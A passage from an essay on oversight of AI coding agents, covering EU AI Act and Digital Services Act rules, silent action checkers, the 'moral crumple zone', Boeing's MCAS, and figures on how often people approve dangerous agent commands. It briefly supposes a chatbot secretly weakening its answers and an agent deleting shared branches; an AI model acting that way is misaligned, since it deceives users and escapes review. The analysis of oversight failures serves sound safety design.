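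The rules usually won't apply to an action checker in a coding agent, because writing ordinary software isn't a high-risk use. They might apply if the agent operates a water supply or critical digital infrastructure and the checker serves as a safety component there. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, but include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Cursor describes its Auto-review as a convenience, but a company could not avoid the rules by describing a checker at a waterworks that way. If an employer adopted a system intended to evaluate developers from their approval records, that system could also fall under Annex III, which covers monitoring workers' performance.

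The amendments list "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. This gives assessors a category for high-risk agents, but it doesn't make coding agents high-risk.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has a stronger rule against silent intervention, but it applies to content moderation. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user's content as illegal or against its terms has to give that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. This covers both removal and reduced visibility, such as ranking a post so low that few people see it. The statement has to give the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision.

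Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain moderation decisions to the users affected, except for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which is roughly spam. The argument for hiding safeguards, that people could use explanations to probe them, is strongest for spam. Everyone else gets an explanation, even though some of them could also use it that way.

Article 17 applies when a code-hosting site hides a developer's project for breaking its terms. It almost certainly doesn't apply when a checker on the developer's computer blocks a command, because the checker isn't restricting content that a hosting service stores for the developer. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that secretly weakens its answers either, because the model wrote the answers. For now, a developer who wants a record of an agent's overrides has to rely mainly on the contract with the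 company and the product's features.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human can be blamed for an automated system's failure, even if they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over.

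A design can set operators up for blame long before any accident. Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly correct an accidental MCAS activation, which made them part of the safety system without their knowledge. When they didn't react as assumed, the failure looked like theirs. Even the Fifth Circuit, in a one-sentence summary of the crashes, attributes them to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes and doesn't mention the faulty sensor data.

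A silent oversight layer shifts blame away from itself by hiding that it caused the problem. In the branch example, the developer's manager would have little reason to suspect the layer, and the company that made it might never receive a complaint.

Suppose the layer had instead shown the developer the agent's original command, and the developer had approved it as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. The record would be complete and would name the developer. But about 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Developers guarding their own work would probably do better, but if most of them would also have approved this prompt, one developer's approval is weak evidence that the developer was unusually careless.

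Companies should therefore measure how well people review prompts before they count human approval as a safeguard. A company that assumes users will stop 90% of dangerous commands expects 10% to get through, but if users stopped them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 86% would get through. Congress now requires aircraft manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times for much the same reason.

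Elish's crumple zone idea can also excuse people too easily. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A developer who chooses that setting on a live database bears much of the responsibility for what follows. So does a developer who spends half a minute reading a prompt that names the shared branches and then approves the deletion. Aviation Week complained that the Ethiopian investigators neglected the crew's role, which would be something like the opposite of a crumple zone.

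Safety specialists use a substitution test for such cases, asking whether a competent colleague in the same position would have acted differently. An oversight layer could make this test practical by saving the prompt exactly as it appeared, how many prompts came before it, and how long the developer took to answer. The company could then show the same prompt to 20 other developers at the same point in a similar session. If 17 of them approve the command, disciplining the first developer will do little to prevent another deletion, and the company should redesign the prompt or block the command.
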